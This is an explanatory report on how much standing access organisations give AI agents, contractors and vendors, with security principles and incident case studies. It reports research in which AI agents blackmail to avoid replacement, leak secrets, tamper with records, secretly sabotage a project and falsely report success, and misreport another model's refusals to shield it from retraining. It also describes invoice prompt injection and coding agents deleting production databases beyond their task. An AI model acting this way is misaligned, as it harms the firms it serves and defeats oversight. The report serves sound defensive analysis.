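# How much power to grant AI agents, contractors and vendors, and what organisations can safely delegate

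## What does it mean to give an agent, a contractor or a vendor standing power?

Organisations hand a great deal of work to outsiders, and much of it requires inside access. A bookkeeper needs to see the books. A company that looks after a firm's computers needs administrator access to change settings, install programs and create accounts. Delegating work therefore usually means delegating power, which is some ability to act on the organisation's systems, money or data. The delegate may be a person or a company. Increasingly it is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

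Standing power is power that a delegate keeps between tasks, such as an office login that still works at weekends. It saves everyone from having to ask for access each time. It also exposes the organisation to whatever the delegate, or anyone who gets hold of the delegate's password, might do with it, and that exposure limits what the organisation is willing to delegate. How much it limits delegation, and whether organisations could delegate more by handing over work without standing power, are questions for computer security, accounting and, more recently, AI safety research.

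### One firm, its invoices and three candidates

A firm with many suppliers may want someone else to check and pay their invoices. It could hire a contractor, such as a freelance bookkeeper, buy invoice-processing software from a vendor, or use an AI agent.

Whoever gets the job does roughly the same things. When an invoice arrives by email, the delegate compares it with the purchase order, which lists what the firm ordered and the price, and with the delivery record, which shows what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. If all three agree, the delegate enters the invoice in the accounting system and pays it through the bank. If they don't, the delegate writes to the supplier or to the colleague who placed the order. Occasionally, a supplier changes banks and someone has to update the account number on file.

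A delegate whose task is to pay suppliers' invoices needs the power to read the invoice mailbox, orders and delivery records, write in the ledger, send money and perhaps change suppliers' bank details. Two firms can delegate the same task but grant very different powers. One lets the delegate prepare payments for a manager to release. Another hands over its online banking login, which also opens the payroll account, because nobody set up a narrower one.

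Custody of a power means holding what is needed to exercise it, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that a computer system accepts as proof of permission), whether or not anyone is using it. If the firm pays its suppliers on Fridays, the contractor has nothing to pay for the rest of the week but still has the password. The contractor could also use the power to pay without having custody of it, for example if a manager logged in, let the contractor run the batch of payments and then logged out.

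In everyday speech, people don't separate the work someone is assigned from what they have the power to do. A manager who says "the new bookkeeper does our invoices now" is describing the bookkeeper's job without saying what else the bookkeeper could do.

### Four measures of power

"Access to the accounting system" is too vague a phrase to base a decision on. Four measures make it more exact.

Scope is the set of systems, accounts and records the power covers. "Email access", for example, could mean access to one invoice mailbox or to all company email.

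Duration is how long the power lasts. It might be an hour or the term of a contract. In practice, the power commonly lasts until somebody remembers to close the account.

Discretion is how much the delegate is free to decide. It is easy to misjudge because delegates' access can allow more than their instructions do. For example, a firm may tell its contractor to pay only approved suppliers but provide a banking login that can send money to any account. The contractor then has a great deal of discretion despite the instruction. Only a limit in the system itself, such as a list of permitted payees that the contractor cannot edit, removes that discretion.

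It also matters whether anyone can undo the effects. A correcting entry can fix a wrong ledger entry, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Even read-only access isn't automatically the safe option, because if a delegate copies the firm's confidential price agreements, no later action makes them confidential again.

A delegate's reach is the most damage it could do with the access it has at a given moment. Scope, discretion and reversibility determine reach, while duration determines how long the firm is exposed to it. A contractor who can empty the bank account for one hour has the same reach during that hour as one who can empty it all year. Shortening access doesn't make that hour any safer, so a proposal to abolish standing power also needs a separate plan for what the delegate can do while it works.

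### How each delegate comes to hold power

An administrator at the firm creates an account for the contractor, much as for a new employee, and assigns it a role such as "accounts payable". The role's permissions were chosen for staff, so they may well include more than the contractor needs for the invoices. The firm may also provide a laptop and network access. The account works until someone switches it off. To do that, the administrator has to know that the contractor has finished, and the person who knows is often a manager in another department.

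A software vendor usually connects its product directly to the firm's accounting system. An employee clicks "connect", logs in and approves a list of the permissions that the product requests. The accounting system then issues the vendor a token. Often it issues two, a short-lived one that gives access to the system and a longer-lived one that the vendor uses to get replacements when the short-lived one expires. The vendor stores the longer-lived token on its own servers and can then get in without anyone at the firm being present. The connection can keep working after the employee who approved it has left the job. The vendor may also store similar tokens for all its other customers in the same place.

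Vendors that maintain computers tend to use a remote administration tool instead, which is a program on each of the firm's machines that takes commands from the vendor's console. It typically runs with administrator rights, so it can control the whole machine, including any accounting software on it.

An AI agent can get power in two ways. The first is to borrow its user's permissions. If an accounts clerk starts the agent, for example, it can read and pay whatever the clerk can, under the clerk's name. This is quick to set up, and the agent can't do anything the clerk isn't permitted to do. But the agent also gets the clerk's many permissions that have nothing to do with invoices, and the firm's logs may not show which of the two acted. The second way is for the firm to give the agent its own identity and credentials. The firm can then limit the agent's permissions to those it needs for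 invoices and trace its actions separately. The agent can also run at night with no employee logged in, which is much of the appeal, but this normally means it keeps its power even when there are no invoices to pay.

The language model does not have to hold a key in either arrangement. It can produce a request to use a tool, and the software around it attaches the key and sends the request on. If an outside company hosts that software, that company has custody of the key, and the firm has two delegates when it meant to have one. TechInformed, reporting on joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and allied agencies, describes systems that create sub-agents to carry out parts of a job without continuous human intervention. The firm then has more delegates still, and has to find out what power each sub-agent inherits.

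Standing power can go further than paying invoices. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents US military personnel build on the GenAI.mil platform are authorised to work with the War Department's most sensitive unclassified data.

### Who counts as an insider

Security specialists call a party with this kind of access an insider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as "any person" who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Knowledge matters because the organisation can't take it back. The firm can close the bookkeeper's account, but the bookkeeper will still know which suppliers the firm pays without much checking.

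Insider threat, on the same page, is the potential for an insider to use that access or understanding to do harm. The harm can be malicious, complacent or unintentional, as when someone emails a sensitive document to a competitor because of a typing error. Many practitioners separately list a further route, in which an outsider takes over an insider's account. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust does so in comments collected in *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026). Insider risk can therefore be defined as the chance of harm through access that the organisation legitimately granted, whether the harm comes from malice, a mistake or an outsider who has taken over the access.

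The freelance bookkeeper is plainly an insider. CISA includes contractors and vendors among the people to whom an organisation gives a badge or device for "regular or continuous access", which comes close to describing standing power. It also has a category of third-party threats, which it divides into individuals who act against the organisation and system flaws that expose the organisation's resources. The AI agent fits neither group well. It is not an individual in the ordinary sense, and a program that chooses its own next step and sends money to the wrong account has done more than expose resources.

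CISA's published definition of an insider covers only human beings, and press accounts indicate that the September 2026 revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, the first since 2020, didn't change that. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* reports that insiders with privileged access could also poison the data from which a model learns, alter the model's parameters or leak information through AI systems that the organisation hasn't approved. In both accounts, AI is something that a person uses or tampers with. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) states explicitly that the guide does not yet cover the insider risk that AI systems themselves create.

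The wording of the definition affects whom an insider-risk programme watches. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and at the AI Policy Network, found that most of the US government frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel", and they conclude that AI models with authorised access fall into a gap. They also call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That is a strong claim to rest largely on behaviour in controlled tests, and they concede that a model that misbehaves in a test won't necessarily do so in deployment. But the case for counting agents as insiders doesn't depend on that claim, because CISA's definition of the threat already includes honest mistakes, and nobody disputes that AI agents make those.

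Only parts of a conventional insider threat programme would carry over to an AI agent. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, an effective programme engages directly with individuals who seem to be moving towards harmful behaviour. It is hard to see what that would mean for invoice software. An effective programme, according to the same article, also controls and tracks access across the organisation, which applies to an agent without any change.

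On 1 May, CISA (2026), the National Security Agency and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released separate guidance on adopting AI agents. CISA's announcement lists privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended) and gaps in accountability among the risks. But an organisation that follows both documents could easily put its bookkeeper under one department and its agent under another, although the two do the same job with the same bank account.

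Some security executives already count AI agents with delegated privileges as insiders, including Haber and, in the comments that Alger gathered, Rex Booth of SailPoint. Both work for companies that sell tools for managing access, so a broad definition suits them commercially. It is still more useful for the firm, because the firm loses the same money whichever delegate misdirects it.

### Two older rules

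The standard rule for sizing a delegate's power is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its work requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the classic statement of the rule, applies it to every program and every user of a system. A version Saltzer published a year earlier, quoted in Seamons (2017), covers "every program and every privileged user". The rule has therefore included software from the start, and it applies to AI agents without amendment. It was meant mainly to limit the damage from accidents, since a program with few privileges can do little harm when it goes wrong.

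The rule is harder to apply to an agent. A programmer who writes an ordinary payment program knows in advance what it will do, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so the firm has to guess what access the job will require. Organisations also seldom follow the rule strictly. If a delegate should have only the access its current job needs, it should have none between jobs. Security engineers call this zero standing privilege, meaning that no person or program keeps elevated access between tasks.

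Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no single party can complete it. David Clark and David Wilson brought the idea from accounting into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), where they argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error in their records. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. The books will then match what happened, unless some of these people conspire.

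For the firm with the invoices, this means at least that whoever can change a supplier's bank details should not also be able to release payments. That makes it harder to hand the whole process to an agent, which is the reason for hiring one. Splitting the work between two copies of the same agent may not help much. Clark and Wilson relied on different people being unlikely to go wrong together, and two copies of one model may well accept the same forged invoice.

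The firm now has better questions to ask than whether it trusts its bookkeeper, vendor or agent. Why is it dangerous for a delegate to hold power even when nobody is using it? What work does that danger stop organisations from delegating? Could organisations delegate more if the delegate never had custody and received only task-bound access, which the firm grants for one task, limits to what the task needs and ends when the task does?

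## Why does holding power turn a trusted party into a risk?

A delegate's access can lead to harm in three ways: the delegate misuses it on purpose, makes an honest mistake with it, or loses control of it to an outsider. For example, a bank will send a payment from a firm's account whether the bookkeeper is stealing, the bookkeeper has misread an account number, or an outsider is using the bookkeeper's login. The firm can therefore lose money through that login even if the bookkeeper is honest, careful and well paid.

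AI agents are open to all three. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that AIs can do harm intentionally, unwittingly or because criminals or a foreign state have subverted them. By March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had drawn up a similar list of reasons why an agent takes dangerous actions. It also includes overeagerness, in which the agent oversteps its permission to get the job done. Overeagerness is hard to classify as either deliberate wrongdoing or a mistake, as when a bookkeeper borrows a manager's password so that suppliers are paid by Friday.

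### Deliberate misuse

A bookkeeper who steals usually has a reason, such as debt, a grievance or pressure from someone else. With AI agents, the worry is instead misalignment, where an agent pursues a goal that conflicts with what the people responsible for it intend. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares such an agent to an employee who sincerely works towards a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals and passes every audit until circumstances change. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect an agent like this. But that is true by definition, because the
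description covers only agents that behave well under test, and it doesn't show how many such agents exist, if any.

In June 2025 Anthropic published Agentic Misalignment, an experiment designed to provoke misuse. The researchers made 16 models from several developers act as agents in a simulated company. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Other scenarios gave it the chance to leak secrets to a competitor. According to a summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer resorted to acts like blackmail and leaking in at least some cases, when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

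The 96% figure comes from a test in which the researchers invented the company and the affair, and designed the dilemma so that the agent could get what it wanted only by doing harm. An employee in trouble can usually complain to someone or look for another way out. An agent that processes invoices will face routine problems, such as misprinted invoices, far more often than a dilemma like this one.

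*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of Anthropic's post, traces the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat without tools. The paper argues that a model given tools and a dilemma treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as AI characters behave in its training text, which probably included a good deal of science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The explanation makes the behaviour less sinister, but a leaked price list harms a firm whether or not the agent was acting out a story.

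Better training reduced the behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining very similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. *Anthropic finds answer* (heise, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the Agentic Misalignment evaluation.

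A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it seems. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling a blackmail test, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Newer models also fail in newer scenarios, including one close to bookkeeping. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a founder who is closing his company and has an agent on his laptop to help with the paperwork. The files show that he paid himself $35,000 as a "consulting fee", and he asks the agent to remove the line that records the payment. Over 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet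 4.6 in none. In another run, GPT-5.5 instead passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer and, after he had told it to stop, warned the investors. The researchers count that as a failure too, because the agent took an irreversible step with private information when it could simply have refused.

In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional AI research project it had objected to. It interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it did so secretly. In one run it replaced the data for a training job with zeros and then reported that the job had succeeded.

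Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios along the way, so their counts can't be used to rank the models or predict how often similar behaviour occurs in real workplaces. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a remark that the situation might be a test. The experiments do show that current models can use legitimate access against the people who granted it, and can hide that they did. A firm therefore can't rule out deliberate misuse by its agent, but nobody can give it a good estimate of how likely that is.

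### Honest mistakes

The harm a mistake does depends largely on how much access the person making it has. If a bookkeeper who can only prepare payments types an extra zero, a manager may catch it before the money leaves. If the bookkeeper can also release payments, the firm pays ten times the invoice amount.

Agents are prone to mistakes about their surroundings. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a resource other people are using for a test copy. Agents can also follow an instruction too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), describes an agent told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible, which might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

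The guidance also describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write to files across a company's devices. A malicious person outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent sees nothing wrong with the request and does both, so the company loses its record of who has been trying to get into its network. If the agent had been permitted to alter only the programs it was updating, the logs would have survived even if it had misjudged the request just as badly.

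### Capture by an outsider

An outsider can gain a bookkeeper's power by stealing their password, often with a fake login page. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that thieves can also take an AI agent's keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them badly. Security software that looks for unusual behaviour may then miss the thief, whose actions appear in the records as a trusted agent's.

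An outsider may not need to steal anything if they can trick the party that holds the power into using it. Security engineers call a program that is tricked this way a confused deputy, a name from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy describes a "nearly true" incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler could write debugging notes to a file the customer named. It also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held Tymshare's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to write to that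 file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers gave it the extra permission. From then on it ran with two sets of permissions, the customer's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because customers sometimes had good reason to write to other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. The engineers added a command for switching between the two sets, then found that some programs needed more than two.

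Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer could have misdirected the notes only by giving the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer didn't have. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

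An AI agent is a confused deputy that is harder to fix. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, anyone who knows the address of the invoice mailbox could, without a password, send an invoice containing a line in white type on a white background that tells the agent the supplier has changed banks and to update the account number before paying.

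In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to give instructions priority, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. David C calls the model "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

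Capabilities would help less here than at Tymshare. An agent with separate capabilities for reading invoices and sending money still has to decide when to use each, and the forged invoice influences that decision. Narrow permissions limit the damage a confused agent can do, but they don't prevent the confusion. David C therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools.

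The joint guidance describes a case close to the firm's own. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. Nobody had thought the tool worth much protection, because it had little power of its own. The attacker can now use the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs attribute these actions to the trusted agent.

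### What restrains a person and what restrains an agent

Even an honest bookkeeper is careful partly because dishonesty risks dismissal, prosecution and the contempt of colleagues. An AI agent has no career or reputation to lose, so although developers can train it to behave well, a firm can't count on deterring it. In the Agentic Misalignment experiment, the prospect of replacement, roughly an agent's equivalent of dismissal, was one of the things that led models to blackmail people.

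People are also slow, which protects firms more than they tend to realise. A bookkeeper who needs a second signature has to find a colleague, wait and perhaps explain the payment, and either of them may notice that something is wrong. If a manager takes ten minutes to read an alert and switch off an agent that makes one payment a second, the agent will have made 600 payments by then.

Agents that run on the same model share the same training, so a situation that makes one fail may well make the others fail too, whereas human bookkeepers have different habits and blind spots. A forger who finds wording that fools one agent can send it to every firm that uses that model. The test in which DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs suggests that failures can be uniform, but they aren't always, since GPT-5.5 did so in 13 of 20 runs.

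Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models report accurately on one another. They showed models records of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing an operator's instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The right answer was no. When told that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals away, five Claude models answered wrongly in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. When the stated consequence was reversed, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong answers fell from 74% to 3%, although the records and the right answer were the same. The researchers had chosen refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to treat as important, so the gap between developers may not hold for other subjects. Even so, a checker can share the leanings of the agent it checks and misreport the agent's behaviour to suit them.

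In other respects agents are easier to restrain than people. An employee who had to request access separately for each of a thousand invoices would soon resign or find a way round the rule. An agent doesn't get bored, and it can process the invoices one at a time without any information about the rest of the business. A developer who finds a fault in an agent can correct it in every copy. RUSI's commentary adds that most AIs still have little ability to act directly on physical objects, so there is less for them to sabotage.

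Martin and Mercer also expect AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones, because they can take in more information and are better at finding patterns in it. They acknowledge that few real cases have come to light. An agent that works entirely through software should be easier to record than a person, who can photograph a screen or talk to a competitor in person. But recording it will help only if somebody can tell bad actions from good ones in the log, which nobody could do in the procurement case.

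### How harmless permissions combine

A firm that reviews permissions one at a time can miss a risk that two of them create together. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and writes notes in a queue, while another reads the queue and releases payments. Even though the email agent can't move money and the payment agent doesn't read outside messages directly, an instruction planted in an email can reach the payment agent through the queue.

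In a July preprint, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a method for finding such combinations. He argues that least privilege isn't enough for agents because it covers only what each one may do by itself. His alternative, least autonomy, also counts what an agent might bring about through others. One agent has potential influence over another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The method counts the permissions of every agent along a chain of such influence as part of the first agent's "effective autonomy". It ignores links that span less of the organisation than a threshold, which each organisation sets for itself.

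Measuring the span takes a little arithmetic. Parisel draws the organisation as a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, departments below it, and individual files, accounts and systems at the ends of the branches. For any two resources, D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both. The distance between them is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, and the more sensitive of the two resources determines it.

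Suppose the sensitivity factor is 1.5. The payment system and the staff newsletter belong to different departments and share only the top level of the organisation, so D = 0 and the distance is 2⁻¹ × 1.5 = 0.75. The payment system and the list of suppliers' bank details are both in the finance department, so D = 1 and the distance is 2⁻³ × 1.5 = 0.1875. Each further level that two resources share divides the distance by four, while the sensitivity factor can at most double it, so location always affects the distance more than sensitivity does.

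In Parisel's worked example, one agent's permissions span a distance of about 0.055. Adding the permissions of the agent it can influence raises the span to about 0.219, even though nobody has granted the first agent anything new.

The distance is a proposed measure of risk in how an organisation has arranged its permissions, not a measured rate of harm. Parisel leaves it to future work to find out how precisely the method identifies real problems. The distance can mislead a firm that uses it alone. Accountants would much rather let one person pay suppliers and edit the newsletter than pay suppliers and change the suppliers' bank details, yet the newsletter combination scores four times as high. Parisel states that the distance doesn't measure how serious an action is, and his method includes a separate check for an agent that can authorise its own access. But the firm has to specify which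 powers authorise which, so it must already have understood the danger.

The model also leaves out time, so an agent that holds two permissions for an hour gets the same score as one that holds them for years.

### Idle power and power in use

Standing power creates risk even when its holder isn't using it. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper spends two hours every Friday paying a firm's suppliers, but the login works all week. For the other 166 hours, about 99% of the week, the firm is exposed and gets no work in return. Someone who steals the password on Saturday can use it on Sunday, when nobody is looking at the account. If the login worked only during the two hours on Friday, the stolen password would be much less useful.

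Permissions that stay in place also tend to pile up. A bookkeeper gets access to the payroll to cover for a sick colleague, the colleague comes back, and nobody removes it. The guidance calls this scope creep. It also describes how permissions can remain after the reasons for granting them no longer hold. In another invented case, a customer support agent gets its permissions at start-up and keeps using them after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, which a fresh check of each request might have prevented. The agencies give no figures for how often any of this happens, but all of it depends on access that continues after it is needed. Ending access with each task would remove most of the problem.

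Other dangers exist only while the delegate is at work. The bookkeeper types the extra zero or acts on the forged invoice during the two hours on Friday afternoon when the job requires access. Ending access between tasks prevents neither error. It does little to stop a dishonest bookkeeper, who can steal during those two hours instead, but it does stop one who turns hostile after the contract ends.

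Unlike a person, an AI agent can't plot anything between tasks, because its model isn't running. The danger during that time is that someone steals its credentials. But many agents start work when an email arrives, and anyone can send an email, so an outsider can decide when the agent uses its power. If the firm replaces the agent's standing access with access it grants automatically for each invoice, a forged invoice will also trigger the grant.

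## What do incidents and surveys show about the power already granted?

Ending a delegate's access between tasks prevents only harm that depends on access the delegate doesn't need at the time. Six incidents from 1995 to June 2026 help show which harms are of that kind. They aren't a representative sample, because incidents tend to become public when they are dramatic or end up in court, while forgotten logins that no one misused go unreported. But each incident left enough of a record to examine which access led to the damage.

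### Access that outlasted its purpose

Opexus, a company in Washington, makes software for processing government records and stores data for US federal agencies. In 2023 and 2024 it hired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, as engineers. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to hacking offences, some of which they had committed while working as federal contractors. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that the company had run seven-year background checks. A seven-year check run in 2023 would go back only to 2016, the year after the guilty pleas.

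The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an Opexus client, found the convictions when it vetted Sohaib for work on its files. Opexus then dismissed both brothers in a video call on 18 February 2025. According to Information Age's *Double trouble*, the company cut off Sohaib's network access during the call but left Muneeb's on, and Muneeb spent the next 56 minutes locking and deleting databases.

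The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* puts the number of deleted databases at about 96. The security firm Mandiant had earlier counted a little over 30, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. Muneeb signed a plea deal but has since tried to withdraw it, according to Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*.

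Opexus helped its clients restore data, but some was permanently lost. Several agencies had to tell members of the public that freedom-of-information requests filed over four days in February had disappeared. The outage affected a month of requests at the Export-Import Bank. Prosecutors also accuse Muneeb of copying more than 1,800 files and stealing tax information on at least 450 people.

If the brothers had held administrator access only during tasks, Opexus would have had nothing to switch off afterwards. The company could also have prevented the problem by applying its existing procedure for closing accounts to both brothers. But standing access stays on until someone removes it, so one oversight left Muneeb inside the network. With access that expires when a task ends, an oversight means only that someone has to request it again.

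The agencies were in a weaker position than their contractor. They had delegated the work to Opexus, which had delegated it to the brothers, and they couldn't close an account on Opexus's network or easily find out what had happened. Opexus wrote to clients that it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, but Mandiant's report described the copied files. An analysis by one of the affected agencies, quoted in Claims Journal, found that this contradiction raised "serious concerns" about the company's claims.

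A time limit on access would not have prevented an incident two and a half weeks earlier. On 1 February, when both brothers still had their jobs, Sohaib searched a database belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work. He found a complainant's password and passed it to Muneeb, who, according to Information Age, used it to get into that person's email. Sohaib was an engineer with current access to the database, so only a limit on which records he could read, or a system that didn't store passwords in readable form, would have stopped him.

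The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 were carried out using a vendor's access. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. It passes the leads to Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records, and needs a token for each company's Salesforce account to do so. Salesloft, which owns Drift, stored those tokens together. The Record reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, from March to June, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

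The intruder then used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's platform, which accepted the tokens because they were valid. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*), though some of them may have lost nothing. By September only 22 companies had confirmed that the thefts affected them (The Hacker News, 2025), but that count leaves out any that kept quiet.

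Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the damage could spread because the intruder had also taken tokens for other services that customers had connected to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure, and had searched the copied Salesforce records for more keys and passwords. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack uses the term "authorization sprawl" for the weakness that lets attackers move between systems with legitimate tokens.

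Salesloft first alerted customers on 20 August, too late for them to prevent most or all of the Salesforce thefts by cancelling their tokens. It asked them to renew their connections but didn't mention that anyone had stolen the old tokens. The advice to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised came only on 28 August, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

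Task-bound access would have prevented most of the theft only if the tokens had been short-lived and narrow, and each customer, or a party other than Salesloft, had controlled their issue. A chatbot works day and night, so if its task is simply "run the chatbot", its access never ends. The customer would have to treat each conversation as a task and issue a token that lasts a few minutes and can only add a lead. A thief who took a day's worth of those tokens would have very little. But if Salesloft could obtain new tokens whenever it liked, an intruder with control of Drift's systems might have been able to do the same.

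### Two agents that deleted too much

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system that programmers use for testing. It ran into credentials that didn't match. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, without asking first.

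An AI agent deleted the volume that held PocketOS's live database, using a Railway token it had found in a file unrelated to its job. This also deleted the volume's backups. The disruption to PocketOS and its customers lasted about 30 hours, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026). Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

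In Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token was long-lived and covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind to choose when creating one. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly had no grace period.

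If the token had expired when the job it was made for ended, it would have been useless to the agent, so the case supports removing standing power. A list of the permissions Crane had deliberately given the agent wouldn't have included deleting his company's database, but the agent could delete it because it could read the file containing the token. A firm that wants to know what its agent can do therefore has to count every key in every folder the agent can open.

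Railway's main repair extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, without changing how long access lasts. If an agent with the same token made the same deletion now, the customer could undo it. For this type of accident, this seems a sturdier fix than shortening access, since it works even when the agent is authorised.

Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection that gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for projects the customer selects. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" is too strong, because fixed tools limit what an agent can do, but it can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing.

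Amazon had a similar accident in December 2025, though it disputes how the incident has been described. The accident disrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The newspaper put the outage at 13 hours. Its sources also said the tool's output did not get the approval that human workers' changes usually would, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

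Amazon blames "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It says the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers got in touch about it. It also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

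Both accounts of the cause could be true, despite Amazon's tone. The role could have been too broad, as Amazon maintains, and Kiro could have made a poor choice within it, as the newspaper's sources maintain. Amazon has an interest in blaming the permissions because it sells Kiro. But even if Amazon is right, the incident is still relevant to delegation, because the error was in deciding how much the agent could do.

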